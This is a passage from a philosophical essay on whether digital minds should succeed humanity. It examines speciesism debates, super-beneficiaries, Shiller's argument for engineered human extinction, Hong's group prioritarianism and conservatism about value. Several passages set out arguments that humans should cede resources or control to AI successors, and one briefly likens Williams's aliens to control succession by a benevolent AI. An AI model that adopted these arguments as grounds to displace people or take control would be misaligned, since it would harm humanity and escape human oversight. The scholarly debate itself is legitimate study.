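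These are respectable results about the psychology of the veil of ignorance, but their implications for ethics are less clear. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2017), in *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, presented their early findings as contrary to Rawls's account. But their footbridge exercise gave participants an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, whereas Rawls withholds such odds. Someone with those odds will survive five times out of six if the man is pushed and once in six if he isn't, so a wish to stay alive is enough to make her favour pushing. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that the findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The findings do so only if we already have reason to trust a veil with equal chances; otherwise, they show that people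 make the choice the veil's design favours.

None of these experiments tested succession. Everyone whose interests were at stake was human, and no choice affected how many people would ever exist, so the total and average views always implied the same ranking of the options. The ventilator study comes closest, because it suggests that people's sense of fairness can depend on which group they belong to. If researchers asked people to choose between H and D without knowing whether they were human or digital, support for H might fall in the same way. But while a 70-year-old imagining being 30 can draw on memories, no participant could remember being a digital mind, and many would probably imagine a human mind inside a machine.

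### Loyalty to one's own kind

A judge can be impartial between individuals without being indifferent between kinds of being. Firth's observer, for instance, may have a general interest in some ways of life over others. Treating those who exist equally also doesn't settle whom to bring into existence. So impartiality alone doesn't require the judge to accept D.

Many philosophers think it does require something close to that, because a preference for humans as such is a prejudice. Peter Singer holds that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, whoever has them. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, he calls human equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". Differences in intelligence or strength therefore do not by themselves justify giving one person's interests more weight than another's. Singer extends the principle to animals and calls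 refusing to do so speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. If pain matters equally in a pig and a person, it is hard to see why it should matter less in a machine that really feels it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference in *The Human Prejudice*. He denied that it involves a belief in humanity's importance to the universe, which he thought an illusion left over from religion. He argued that human beings are, unsurprisingly, more important to us. Critics want us to care instead about properties such as self-awareness or rationality. But if those properties count because we value them, we value humanity too. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the critics have brought back the cosmic scale of importance they were supposed to have given up.

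Bernard Williams also thought that racism works differently from a preference for human beings. Few racists, when challenged, have rested their case on race alone. They have made false claims about intelligence or character that fail under examination. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help before finding out how rational the occupants are. Williams granted that this difference doesn't prove the preference innocent, since people might hold a prejudice too deeply to give reasons for it.

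According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), a defence of Bernard Williams, the ethicist Julian Savulescu makes that point. Savulescu argues that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason without making false claims to support it. He adds that species membership depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, which are morally arbitrary, and that pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Grau replies that if some reasons don't depend on what we care about, a reason to care about humanity might be among them.

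Savulescu also imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. Most of us would go on treating our silicon neighbours as before, and from this he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau instead concludes that we would still regard these neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with biochemistry.

If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity rules out digital heirs less reliably than it appears to. Someone loyal to humanity in the everyday sense might accept uploaded people, or digital minds that grew up in human families and told human jokes, while rejecting minds that shared nothing with us except the capacity for pleasure. Designers who let deliberators keep this loyalty would still have to decide who counts as "human", and a broad definition could admit most of D.

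One part of Bernard Williams's case against the comparison with racism doesn't apply well to digital minds. He points out that oppressed groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals will never ask for a justification. He thought the only question about our relation to animals is how we should treat them. Digital minds could ask for a justification and argue with the answer. Williams recognized that beings who could do this would change things, and he used a story about aliens to consider the possibility.

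Bernard Williams's aliens are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate and others want to resist. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams regards as an ethical idea we already have, comparable to a threatened people's loyalty to its culture. He admits that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. Principles shared with the aliens might also support living apart, like the proposal to divide near and distant space, but if the two species have to live together, those principles may not protect our peculiarities.

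So far the story resembles control succession by a benevolent AI. He then supposes that the aliens, after fair and careful study, conclude that humans will never improve and that this part of the universe will be better without them. People who think morality must rest on principles any rational being could share might have to agree. They could not be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't "just another self-serving prejudice". He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

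Singer, whom Grau quotes, answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove us, but says that if one did, and it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct and accept the decision. Savulescu says that self-interest could justify resistance, though he also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because the challenge was to find a moral reason to resist. Singer's reply is more consistent, but it assumes that we can settle what is right before considering whether loyalty to humanity counts, which Bernard Williams denied.

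Even a judge who accepts such loyalty has to decide how much it weighs, and Grau deliberately leaves that open. In the example of H and D, a spectator who adds up welfare would have to count each unit of human welfare more than 800 times as heavily as a digital unit before preferring H. Few people who describe themselves as slightly partial to humanity mean a weight that large. For a judge who compares averages, a small preference can be decisive. If the digital minds had a welfare of 12, counting human welfare a little over 1.2 times as heavily would be enough to restore the choice of H.

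Loyalty can also be something other than a multiplier on the value of one's own kind. The mother who would not exchange her children for a happier family would probably not exchange them for a thousand such families either, and she need not think that her neighbours should prefer her children to their own. A rule permitting everyone to favour their own kind in this way treats all kinds alike. But it would also permit digital minds to favour theirs, so once they sat on the panel, the panel could no longer use the rule to decide whom to choose.

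## Counting only welfare

If a panel cannot use loyalty to choose between humans and digital minds, it needs another way to compare the two futures, and philosophers most often use welfare. Welfarism is the view that an outcome's value depends only on how well off the beings in it are. An impartial welfarist has no bias against humans, whichever device made her impartial. But energy and matter are limited, so if digital minds can turn them into more welfare than humans can, she will need a reason to give humans any.

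### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, and objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers may one day be able to build such creatures. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more welfare from a given amount of resources than any human can. They list nine routes to one, some of which depend on what welfare consists of.

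Digital minds need fewer resources than humans, which is an advantage on almost any theory of welfare. They need hardware and electricity but no farmland, plumbing or doctors. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Speed is another advantage, because computer components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a digital mind might live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware, so each year of experience still uses about as much hardware, but one individual can benefit from far more resources than a human could use. Size may matter too, since the most efficient size for a mind is unlikely to be exactly ours. If welfare rises more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger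 mind, many small minds would produce the most welfare from the same resources, and if it rises faster, a few very large ones would.

Shulman and Bostrom also include rapid copying. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses population size with efficiency. A huge digital population would produce a lot of welfare, but it might use a lot of energy to do so.

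Other routes depend on a particular theory of welfare. If welfare is pleasure minus pain, as hedonists think, a designer could increase it by leaving out states such as boredom and hunger, which humans have because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Digital pleasures might also be more intense than any a human brain can produce. A few seconds in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no meal or mating adds nearly as much to its reproductive success per second, so evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. A designer could correct this imbalance. The forum post replies that a mind that never tires of a pleasure may get stuck repeating it, and doubts that the greatest possible pleasure differs between minds.

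If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the beneficiary that takes the fewest resources to satisfy is one that wants very little. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some theorists exclude unreasonable desires, such as a man's ambition to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, but they would probably still count the desires of a mind that wanted friendship and knowledge and found both in virtual reality. Giving machines extremely strong desires is a less promising way to increase their welfare relative to ours. The standard mathematics of preference measures how much an agent wants one thing compared with another, and it provides no common scale for comparing the strength of a machine's desires with a person's.

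On an objective-list theory, certain things make a life better whether or not one enjoys or wants them. The list often includes knowledge, friendship, achievement and moral virtue, and a digital mind might exceed us in all four. It could start life with perfect motives, for instance, whereas every human adult has sometimes behaved badly. But a mind that pursued one of these goods as far as possible might neglect the others. If a good life needs balance, that mind could end up worse off than an ordinary person.

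The evidence for all this is thin. The forum post notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little support even for the claim that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. The survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts how much of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for it. Those who expected little cited technical barriers and the lack of any commercial reason to build such minds. Companies have no obvious motive to make minds extremely happy, but they have a clear motive to make them cheap to run, so low running costs are probably the most plausible of the nine routes.

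### A proposal to step aside

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) recommends acting on this advantage. Shiller argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. This would be experiential succession, and control would also pass to the artificial creatures because no humans would remain to govern.

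The argument starts by assuming that technology will let us make minds like ours in every way that matters morally, able to be conscious, fall in love and write novels. It also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out our worst traits. Evolution selected for survival, not happiness, and gave us ageing, cruelty and desires we can't fulfil, but a designer would not have to copy these.

Shiller adds a moral premise to these, the Future Beneficence Principle: if we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who those generations will be. Most people already accept the corresponding principle about harm. They think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate, even though a different policy would have led to different people being born, so the people who suffered would owe their existence to our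 decision. Shiller sees no good way to accept one principle and reject the other. When our choice determines who will exist, we don't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. A duty not to make the future worse can then only be a duty not to choose the future with less welfare, which amounts to a duty to choose the one with more. Most large policies also do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, hardly any would be permissible.

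The last premise is that resources are finite, so every human life uses land and energy that could support better artificial lives. Given all four premises, replacing ourselves is the beneficent choice.

Under Shiller's proposal, artificial successors would replace humans gradually, without early deaths or coercion. Each generation would have fewer children, and the last humans would have their successors for company. A right to decide whether to have children might make it permissible to refuse, so Shiller concludes only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

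One might object that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could give AIs whatever obstacles make a life better, and that humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of misery already. He also doesn't think improving humans would be a good alternative, because human bodies are hard to repair and would still need food and space.

The weakest point is the comparison with climate change. People who feel obliged to leave a habitable planet may be thinking of an obligation to their descendants. They can agree that it doesn't matter which descendants are born and still deny that machines would do just as well as heirs. Shiller uses "future generations" to mean whoever comes next, and a reader who accepts that usage has already conceded much of the conclusion. Shiller admits that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of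 its assumptions. He suggests that they could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, claim that humans have an irreplaceable value, or hold that we owe future generations very little.

### Ten digital minds for one human

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) wants to resist replacement but first shows that many theories support it. Suppose that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare. The principle Hong calls "beneficent replacement" holds that replacing one happy human with ten such minds always makes a population better. The table sets the human's welfare at 1 and shows the value of each side of the exchange on the main theories.

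| View | One human | Ten digital minds | Is the exchange an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up welfare | 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Average, starting with 100 humans | Average of 1 | Average of about 10 | Yes |
| Prioritarian: add up the square roots of welfare | 1 | 10 × √100 = 100 | Yes |
| Prioritarian, ignoring welfare above the human maximum | 1 | 10 or more | Yes |
| Critical level of 0.5: add up welfare above 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 | Yes |
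| Weak person-affecting | Better for nobody | More welfare | It can be |
| Strong person-affecting | Better for nobody | Better for nobody | Neither better nor worse |

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Taking the square root of welfare has this effect, because each extra unit adds less than the one before. Under this rule, the exchange still multiplies value by 100. Even a prioritarian who gives no credit for welfare beyond what the happiest human can have must count ten good lives as better than one.

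On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. With a threshold of *c*, the human contributes 1 − *c* and the digital minds contribute 10 × (100 − *c*), so the exchange is an improvement whenever *c* is below 111. Avoiding this result requires a threshold of at least 111, which would mean that even very happy human lives make the world worse.

Person-affecting views are more promising. On a weak version, being better for someone is one important way for an outcome to be better, but there are others, such as containing more welfare, and these can still make the exchange an improvement. On a strong version, an outcome can be better only by being better for someone. Never being born is not worse for the human, and existing is not better for the digital minds than never existing.

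It follows that the two populations are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good and one of the digital minds then became happier at nobody's expense, the digital population would be better than it was, and so better than the human one. But on the strong view the digital population can't be better, because nobody who exists in the human population would gain.

A strong person-affecting view protects humanity only weakly. It gives us no reason to create digital minds, but also none to have human children. It forbids harming existing people for the sake of digital minds that don't yet exist. Once digital minds exist, though, they can benefit from resources like anyone else, and one that can run a thousand times faster has a great deal to gain. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict version implies we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations,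 which most people won't accept. As the forum post points out, one can believe that adding happy people is morally neutral without accepting the strict version, but would then need a separate account of what makes one population better than another.

Beneficent replacement concerns one human at a time. To reach a conclusion about humanity as a whole, Hong imagines that the universe's resources support 100 humans, then replaces them one by one until only 1,000 digital minds remain. If each replacement is an improvement, the final population is the best.

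The chain rests on several assumptions. Each exchange must be an improvement whatever the population looks like, even when the human given up is the last on Earth. The rate of exchange must also stay the same, which rules out humans becoming lonelier as their neighbours disappear. And "better than" must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some philosophers reject transitivity, partly because of chains like this one, but someone who accepts the total view doesn't need the chain. She can compare its ends directly, with 100 units of welfare at one and 100,000 at the other. The chain also shows only which population is best. To conclude that we should bring it about, one must also assume, as Hong does for the sake of argument, that we ought to do whatever has the best consequences.

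### A share for humanity

Hong holds fixed the judgment that sacrificing all of humanity to Nozick's monster would be wrong, and looks for a welfarist theory that implies it. He starts from cases in which people seem to care about groups. For example, a new shopping centre might bring 1,000 people more welfare in total than a nature reserve would bring 100 polar bears. Many of us would still choose the reserve if we would otherwise lose the polar bears altogether.

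Group prioritarianism applies the prioritarian idea to groups instead of individuals. If *w*ₛ is the total welfare of the digital super-beneficiaries and *w*ₕ the total welfare of humans, the value of the outcome is

*O* = *g*(*w*ₛ) + *g*(*w*ₕ),

where *g* is a function that rises ever more slowly. The better off a group already is, the less good it does to benefit it further.

Suppose humans get *x* per cent of all resources and produce *x* units of welfare with it. Digital minds get the rest and are 1,000 times as efficient, so they produce 1,000 × (100 − *x*). If *g* is the square root, the best division is the one that maximizes

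√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)).

At that point, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference, which means that 1/√*x* = √1,000/√(100 − *x*). Squaring both sides gives 100 − *x* = 1,000*x*, so *x* = 100/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. (If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01 per cent, which matches a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom suggest.)

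With a logarithm the result is very different. The value of the outcome is then

log *x* + log 1,000 + log (100 − *x*).

The efficiency of digital minds now adds only a constant, log 1,000, which doesn't affect the best division. Humans get 50 per cent, and they would get the same if digital minds were a billion times as efficient. The same calculation can give almost any division, depending on the curve chosen.

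| Function *g*(*w*) | Best human share |
|---|---|
| *w* (a straight line) | 0% |
| Square root of *w* | 0.1% |
| Cube root of *w* | 3.1% |
| Logarithm of *w* | 50% |
| −1/*w* | 96.9% |

It is hard to see what could justify choosing one row over another. Most people who want to give priority to disadvantaged groups have no opinion on whether that priority should follow a square root or a logarithm, and nothing in the polar-bear case would help them choose. Yet the choice determines whether humanity gets a thousandth of the universe or nearly all of it. The square root also gives humanity little protection. If the digital minds took the final 0.1 per cent as well, the value of the outcome would fall by only about 0.05 per cent.

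How the groups are drawn matters just as much. If each individual is a separate group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like the total view. Both views favour replacement. With a logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so counting nine kinds of digital mind as separate groups would reduce humanity's share to a tenth. Treating humans on Earth and humans on Mars as separate groups, with all digital minds as a third, would raise it to two thirds. Hong suggests that groups count when membership helps explain large differences in welfare. This separates humans from super-beneficiaries, but it may also separate many kinds of digital mind from one another, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ more than a human differs from a cat.

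Hong thinks that defining the relevant groups requires judgments about which divisions are better, so we can't define the groups first and work out the fair division afterwards. This is a respectable method in philosophy, but it means that people who disagree about replacement will probably define the groups differently.

The theory also needs a rule so that creating groups doesn't count as improving the world. If a group's value is the square root of its total welfare, a population with a total welfare of 1,000 has a value of about 32. If the majority began to oppress bald people slightly, splitting the population into two groups with about 500 each, the value would rise to about 45. To avoid this, Hong proposes that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable. Creating super-beneficiaries would then make the world neither better nor worse, but once they existed, letting humanity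 die out would make it worse. However, the rule also implies that creating an oppressed group doesn't make the world worse. Hong is inclined to accept it "in the interests of humanity".

Hong is open about this, and aims only to explore what a welfarist defence of humanity would look like. But someone undecided about replacement would have little reason to choose these settings. The theory may also count more than welfare, since under it two futures with the same number of lives at the same levels of welfare could differ in value because of who belongs to which group.

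### If the machines may feel nothing

The argument so far assumes that the digital minds are conscious, and Hong deliberately sets aside any doubt about this. In practice, a judge would have to decide without knowing. Suppose a certain amount of resources produces 1 unit of welfare if spent on a human. If spent on digital minds, it produces 1,000 units if they are conscious and none if they aren't. The expected welfare from digital minds is then 1,000*p*, where *p* is the probability that they are conscious, and this is greater than 1 whenever *p* is greater than 0.1 per cent. A judge who accepts the total view and maximizes expected value should therefore give everything to the digital minds even if she is 99.8 per cent sure that they aren't conscious.

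Other views set a higher threshold. Hong's exchange of ten minds for one human multiplies value by 100 for a prioritarian who uses square roots, so she needs the probability of consciousness to be above 1 per cent. One who ignores all welfare above the human maximum needs about 10 per cent. We can apply the same reasoning to group prioritarianism with a square root, leaving aside the rule about incomparable groups. Humanity's best share then rises from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent if the chance of consciousness is one in ten, and to 91 per cent if it is one in a hundred.

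The calculation also assumes that conscious digital minds would be happy. If they might instead be as miserable as they would otherwise be happy, the total view favours them only if the chance of good lives exceeds the chance of bad ones by more than 0.1 percentage points. That margin is small, but the experts in the survey leaned only slightly toward expecting good lives, and a judge who shares their doubts could easily conclude that it isn't met.

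If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, consciousness may not matter at all. A machine can have preferences, in the sense of pursuing goals intelligently, whether or not it feels anything. Someone who holds this view could fill a galaxy with unfeeling machines that want there to be at least fourteen stars, and count the result as a great success because that preference is satisfied. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory of welfare.

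Several groups of philosophers would reject the bet itself. Some, including Lara Buchak, hold that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. One simple version squares the probability of winning, which raises the threshold from 0.1 per cent to about 3.2 per cent. Caution seems reasonable when losing would mean a universe that nobody experiences, but people who think the odds are even would still take the bet.

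Others say that we may ignore very small probabilities, because otherwise anyone could control us by promising a large enough reward. A chance of one in a thousand is probably too large to ignore, since people buy insurance against less likely events. But the chance needed for the judge to hand the universe to digital minds falls as their assumed efficiency rises. If they could be a billion times as efficient as humans, a chance of one in a billion would be enough.

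A judge may also be unsure which theory of value is correct. According to Shulman and Bostrom, some ways of handling this uncertainty imply that she should give everything to super-beneficiaries, even if she thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that she should reserve something for existing humans, even if she thinks giving super-beneficiaries everything would probably be better.

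### Rights, attachments and other goods

Many people's first reaction to replacement is that humans have rights. On many moral theories, giving away everything you own is admirable but not required, and taking what other people own is wrong, however much good it would do. These theories protect existing people from being sacrificed, but they give little reason to reject Shiller's proposal, in which people die of old age and have fewer children, because people who are never born have no rights.

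Digital minds would have rights too. If they could claim the same basic income as humans and copied themselves freely, an equal payment might soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government aimed at equal benefits instead, it would tend to pay for a year of digital life before a day of human life. The forum post's reply is that disabled people often receive more support because they need more, so humans could receive larger payments without unfair discrimination. This seems right in principle, but the government might not be able to afford those payments. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that we should avoid the problem by not creating such beings.

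A different reply comes from *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011), which defends a bias toward keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. On this view, a person who destroys a fine statue to make room for a slightly better one misunderstands why the statue mattered, because she treats it as a container for beauty. An impartial welfarist makes a similar mistake if she treats people as containers for welfare.

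Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises several difficulties for Cohen, including that we have no reason to preserve a pleasant sensation if we could have a more pleasant one instead, or to keep a sandcastle forever. Cohen's bias also applies to whatever already exists, so it defends humanity only if humans were here first. If digital minds had already replaced humanity, the bias would provide a reason to keep the digital civilization and none to bring humans back from stored embryos.

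Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, bases the reason on our attachments. We love humanity, and we value things that would end with it, such as songs, friendships and jokes. Much of what we do would also lose value if nobody came after us, as a researcher's work would if nobody were left to continue it. In a review of the book, Hilary Greaves objects that this describes how people care about the future without showing that they should. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations will also ask why we should love humanity. The objection is serious if the panel is looking for an independent moral truth. If the panel's verdict only expresses what informed people want, Scheffler may have given the kind of answer it needs.

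Nebel prefers a third version, on which we should preserve things for their own sake when being preserved is good for them. This clearly applies to living people. It would count against Shiller's gradual extinction only if it also applied to humanity as a whole, and we would have to believe that dying out is bad for humanity itself, beyond any harm to individual humans. Nebel is willing to make similar claims about ecosystems and friendships, but many philosophers are not.

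It is also unclear how much weight any of these reasons carries. Philosophers usually illustrate them with replacements that are only slightly better, and Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, defines the view in terms of a "somewhat" more valuable replacement. Quigley explains it by saying that we become attached to things in our lives and that breaking attachments is painful. That pain is a good reason to keep an old house instead of building a slightly better one, but it might not count for much against a thousandfold gain in welfare.

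One could instead give humanity a value of its own and add it to the welfare of the people who live. Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that trying to sustain it is the right response. In the earlier choice between future H, with 10 billion humans and 100 billion units of welfare, and future D, with no humans and 80,000 billion units, H is better only if humanity's own value exceeds 79,900 billion units, or 799 times the welfare of everyone in H.

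*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) describes a problem with additions of this kind. If humanity has value apart from the welfare of its members, its survival could be better than extinction even if everyone's life was bad. A value as large as 79,900 billion would have the appalling implication that a future with ten billion people at a welfare of −7,000 each is better than extinction, even though each of them would suffer far more than anyone in H or D enjoys. Frick and Scheffler would avoid this by saying that humanity must flourish for its survival to be worth securing. Fanciullo considers such restrictions arbitrary, but they need not be. A marriage can be worth preserving for its own sake and stop being so once both spouses are miserable. However, if the value disappears at a precise point between good lives and bad ones, making a single life slightly worse could destroy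 all 79,900 billion units of it.

Diversity is another good that humans might contribute. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, and that a few small communities would be enough to preserve our species. *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks whether very similar lives should count in full. If near-duplicates count for less, a trillion copies of one contented program may be worth little, which favors humans. But humans also resemble one another, whereas Nozick's monster is unique, so the same idea strengthens the case for giving it resources.

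Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, claim that humans collectively have absolute value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should consider a successor only if extinction threatens us anyway. Absolute value can't be outweighed, so this would block replacement. But the digital minds in Hong's example would also have these traits, so they would presumably have the same absolute value. A defender of humanity needs something that digital minds can't share, and our history is the best candidate. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) observes that consequentialists can count historical significance as valuable in itself. They could then say that something is lost when the people who continue a history are gone, but they would still have to decide how much.

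### Which premise does the work

The case for replacement combines impartiality, welfarism and the assumption that digital minds are more efficient. Changing one of these at a time shows what each contributes.

An impartial welfarist favours whoever produces welfare more efficiently, and favours AI only because of a forecast that engineering will make digital minds more efficient than humans. If digital minds produced half as much welfare as humans from the same resources, the welfarist would give everything to humans. Better information could overturn the forecast, but doubt alone will not, because the threshold for consciousness is low.

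Impartiality matters less than one might expect, because counting human welfare ten times as heavily would not offset a thousandfold advantage in efficiency. *Eigenism* abandons impartiality more thoroughly. On this theory, an agent adds up everyone's welfare, weighting each being's by its connectedness to the agent, which depends on shared memories, projects and relationships. A mayor who follows it would not sell Chicago's parks to power an ecstatic supercomputer, because the supercomputer has no connection to the city.

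The theory also discourages mass copying, because it divides the credit for any shared part of a pattern among all who carry it. This works well against a hundred trillion barely happy digital minds, but less well against super-beneficiaries. Suppose humans carry the whole of their community's pattern and have a welfare of 1, so that the sum is 1. If digital minds with 100 times that welfare replaced them and carried only 2 per cent of the pattern, perhaps language and general knowledge, the sum would be 0.02 × 100, or 2. Unless the theory ignores such generic overlap altogether, it would rank the replacement higher, even though it favours the community's own pattern.

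A judge can also be impartial and still refuse to replace anyone. She might hold that every civilization that already exists and is going well has a claim to continue. This view gives humans no special status, since it would protect a digital civilization in the same way. But it isn't welfarism, because it lets the fact that a civilization already exists count against a gain in welfare.

The step from advantage to replacement therefore depends on an assumption most welfarists share, that the welfare of new beings can make up for the absence of others. Strong person-affecting views also count only welfare, but they reject this assumption and so do not favour replacement. On the total view, even if digital minds were only 1 per cent more efficient than humans, the best outcome would contain no humans, whereas the square-root version of group prioritarianism would leave humans 49.75 per cent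 of the resources.

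## More rationality and consistency

Someone who accepts the total view and also wants human heirs has to give up one or the other. Advice to be rational is of limited use to her because "rational" has a thin sense and a thick one. Thin rationality requires only that her preferences be consistent and that she choose suitable means to her ends. Thick rationality adds further demands, such as simple and general principles and freedom from bias. A preference for human heirs easily meets the thin requirements, but whether it meets the thick ones depends on who chooses them.

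### What thin rationality allows

Suppose Ana prefers the human future H to the digital future D, and D to an empty universe, E. Her ranking isn't circular, so nobody can charge her a small fee for each of a series of trades that leaves her back where she started, but poorer.

The standard theory of rational choice also requires her to treat risks consistently. There must be some gamble between H and E that she finds exactly as good as the certainty of D. If that gamble gives H a 90 per cent chance, she should accept up to a 10 per cent risk of an empty universe to get human heirs instead of digital ones. The theory would also permit 50 or 99 per cent. But once she settles on 90 per cent, she cannot consistently choose a policy with a 20 per cent risk of E over the certainty of D. It would also be inconsistent for her to work at a company that she expected to bring about D, unless the job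 served some other end that she valued more. She could avoid both inconsistencies and still prefer human heirs.

Many economists think it irrational to favour something because it already exists. Many of them also assume that reasons depend on what people want, and Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that, on this assumption, they can't show that the preference is irrational. Better information will not always remove this preference, since people show it even when they know as much about the alternatives as about what they have. A designer could tell deliberators to ignore what already exists, much as Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's natural talents from them. But Nebel objects that this removes the preference by stipulation. The designer would be assuming that the preference is a mistake, when the procedure was supposed to establish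 whether it is.

Another objection is that the preference for human heirs is arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who dreads pain on every day except future Tuesdays, when he is indifferent to it. Most people find this irrational, and one explanation is that "Tuesday" doesn't mark a real division in nature. "Our descendants" might seem arbitrary too, because whom it refers to depends on who is speaking. But the same is true of "me", and a rule against such terms would make it irrational to prefer one's own comfort. Nebel defends "now" in the same way. The explanation also misses some arbitrary aims. A woman whose greatest ambition is to count negatively charged particles seems no more sensible than Parfit's man, though electric charge is as real a division as any in nature. Nebel concludes that a preference seems arbitrary when nothing about its object gives us a reason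 for it. The panel was supposed to decide whether anything about human heirs gives us such a reason.

### Three judgments that can't all be true

Ana also holds three moral judgments:

- (a) It is wrong to replace humans with happier digital minds.
- (b) It is fine for each human generation to give way to a happier one.
- (c) Nothing morally relevant separates the two cases.

Any two of these imply that the third is false. If (b) and (c) are true, for example, replacing humans is fine.

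Suppose Ana is 90 per cent confident of (a), 95 per cent confident of (b) and 60 per cent confident of (c). At most two of the judgments can be true, so consistent probabilities can't add up to more than 200 per cent. Hers add up to 245 per cent, so she must lower them by at least 45 percentage points in total. The table shows what happens if she takes the whole reduction from a single judgment.

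| Judgment that gives way | Confidence in (a) | Confidence in (b) | Confidence in (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 45% | 95% | 60% |
| (b) | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| (c) | 90% | 95% | 15% |

Every row is consistent, and thin rationality has nothing more to offer her.

A procedure that favors simple principles will tend to choose the first row, because a single principle, that a happier population may replace a less happy one, then covers both cases. Keeping (a) and (b) requires a special clause about digital minds, which looks ad hoc. A procedure that favors firm intuitions will tend to choose the last row, because Ana started out least sure of (c). Reflective equilibrium could end in either row, depending on how much weight it gives to simplicity. Physicists trust simple theories partly because they have predicted experimental results well. Ethics has no comparable record, so the designer has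 to choose the weight, which is partly a value judgment.

However, simplicity need not count against humans. The principle "Every lineage may continue through its own offspring, and outsiders may not displace it" is also short and covers both cases, and it supports (a) and (b). Simplicity counts against (a) mainly when designers look for simple principles about welfare.

Ana could also defend dropping (c) by finding a real difference between the cases. A couple who expected their children to be slightly less happy than themselves could still have them, grow old and die without doing anything wrong, so the passing of generations can be acceptable even when the next one won't be happier. Perhaps it is acceptable because everyone dies anyway and children carry on what their parents began. If so, (b) doesn't support replacement, however happy the replacements are. One opponent of AI succession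 illustrates the difference with chimpanzees. They might evolve into humans, with each generation endorsing the next. That would be very different from a case where they kept llamas for meat and the llamas became clever and good, painlessly sterilized the chimpanzees and took over the planet.

This defence protects a family line, but that line need not stay biological. Imagine a thousand human generations, each welcomed by its parents and born with slightly more of its brain in hardware than they had, until the last is entirely digital. If descent and endorsement are what matter, Ana has no grounds to object to this outcome, even though no biological humans are left.

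### The same mind in a different material

The usual support for (c) comes from two principles in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in the material that implements them. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

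Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that rejecting the first principle would be like racism, because whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour. In support of the second, they point out that few people now think moral status depends on caste or bloodline, and that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, add that if we created an AI with moral status, we would probably have extra duties to it because we had created it.

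The principles support (c) best when the digital heirs have the same minds that the happier human children would have had. It is hard to see why those minds should count for less because they run on chips. But most of what makes super-beneficiaries attractive to a welfarist is a difference in function or experience, and the principles don't cover such differences. (Low running costs are an exception, since an exact digital copy of a human mind might also be cheap to run.)

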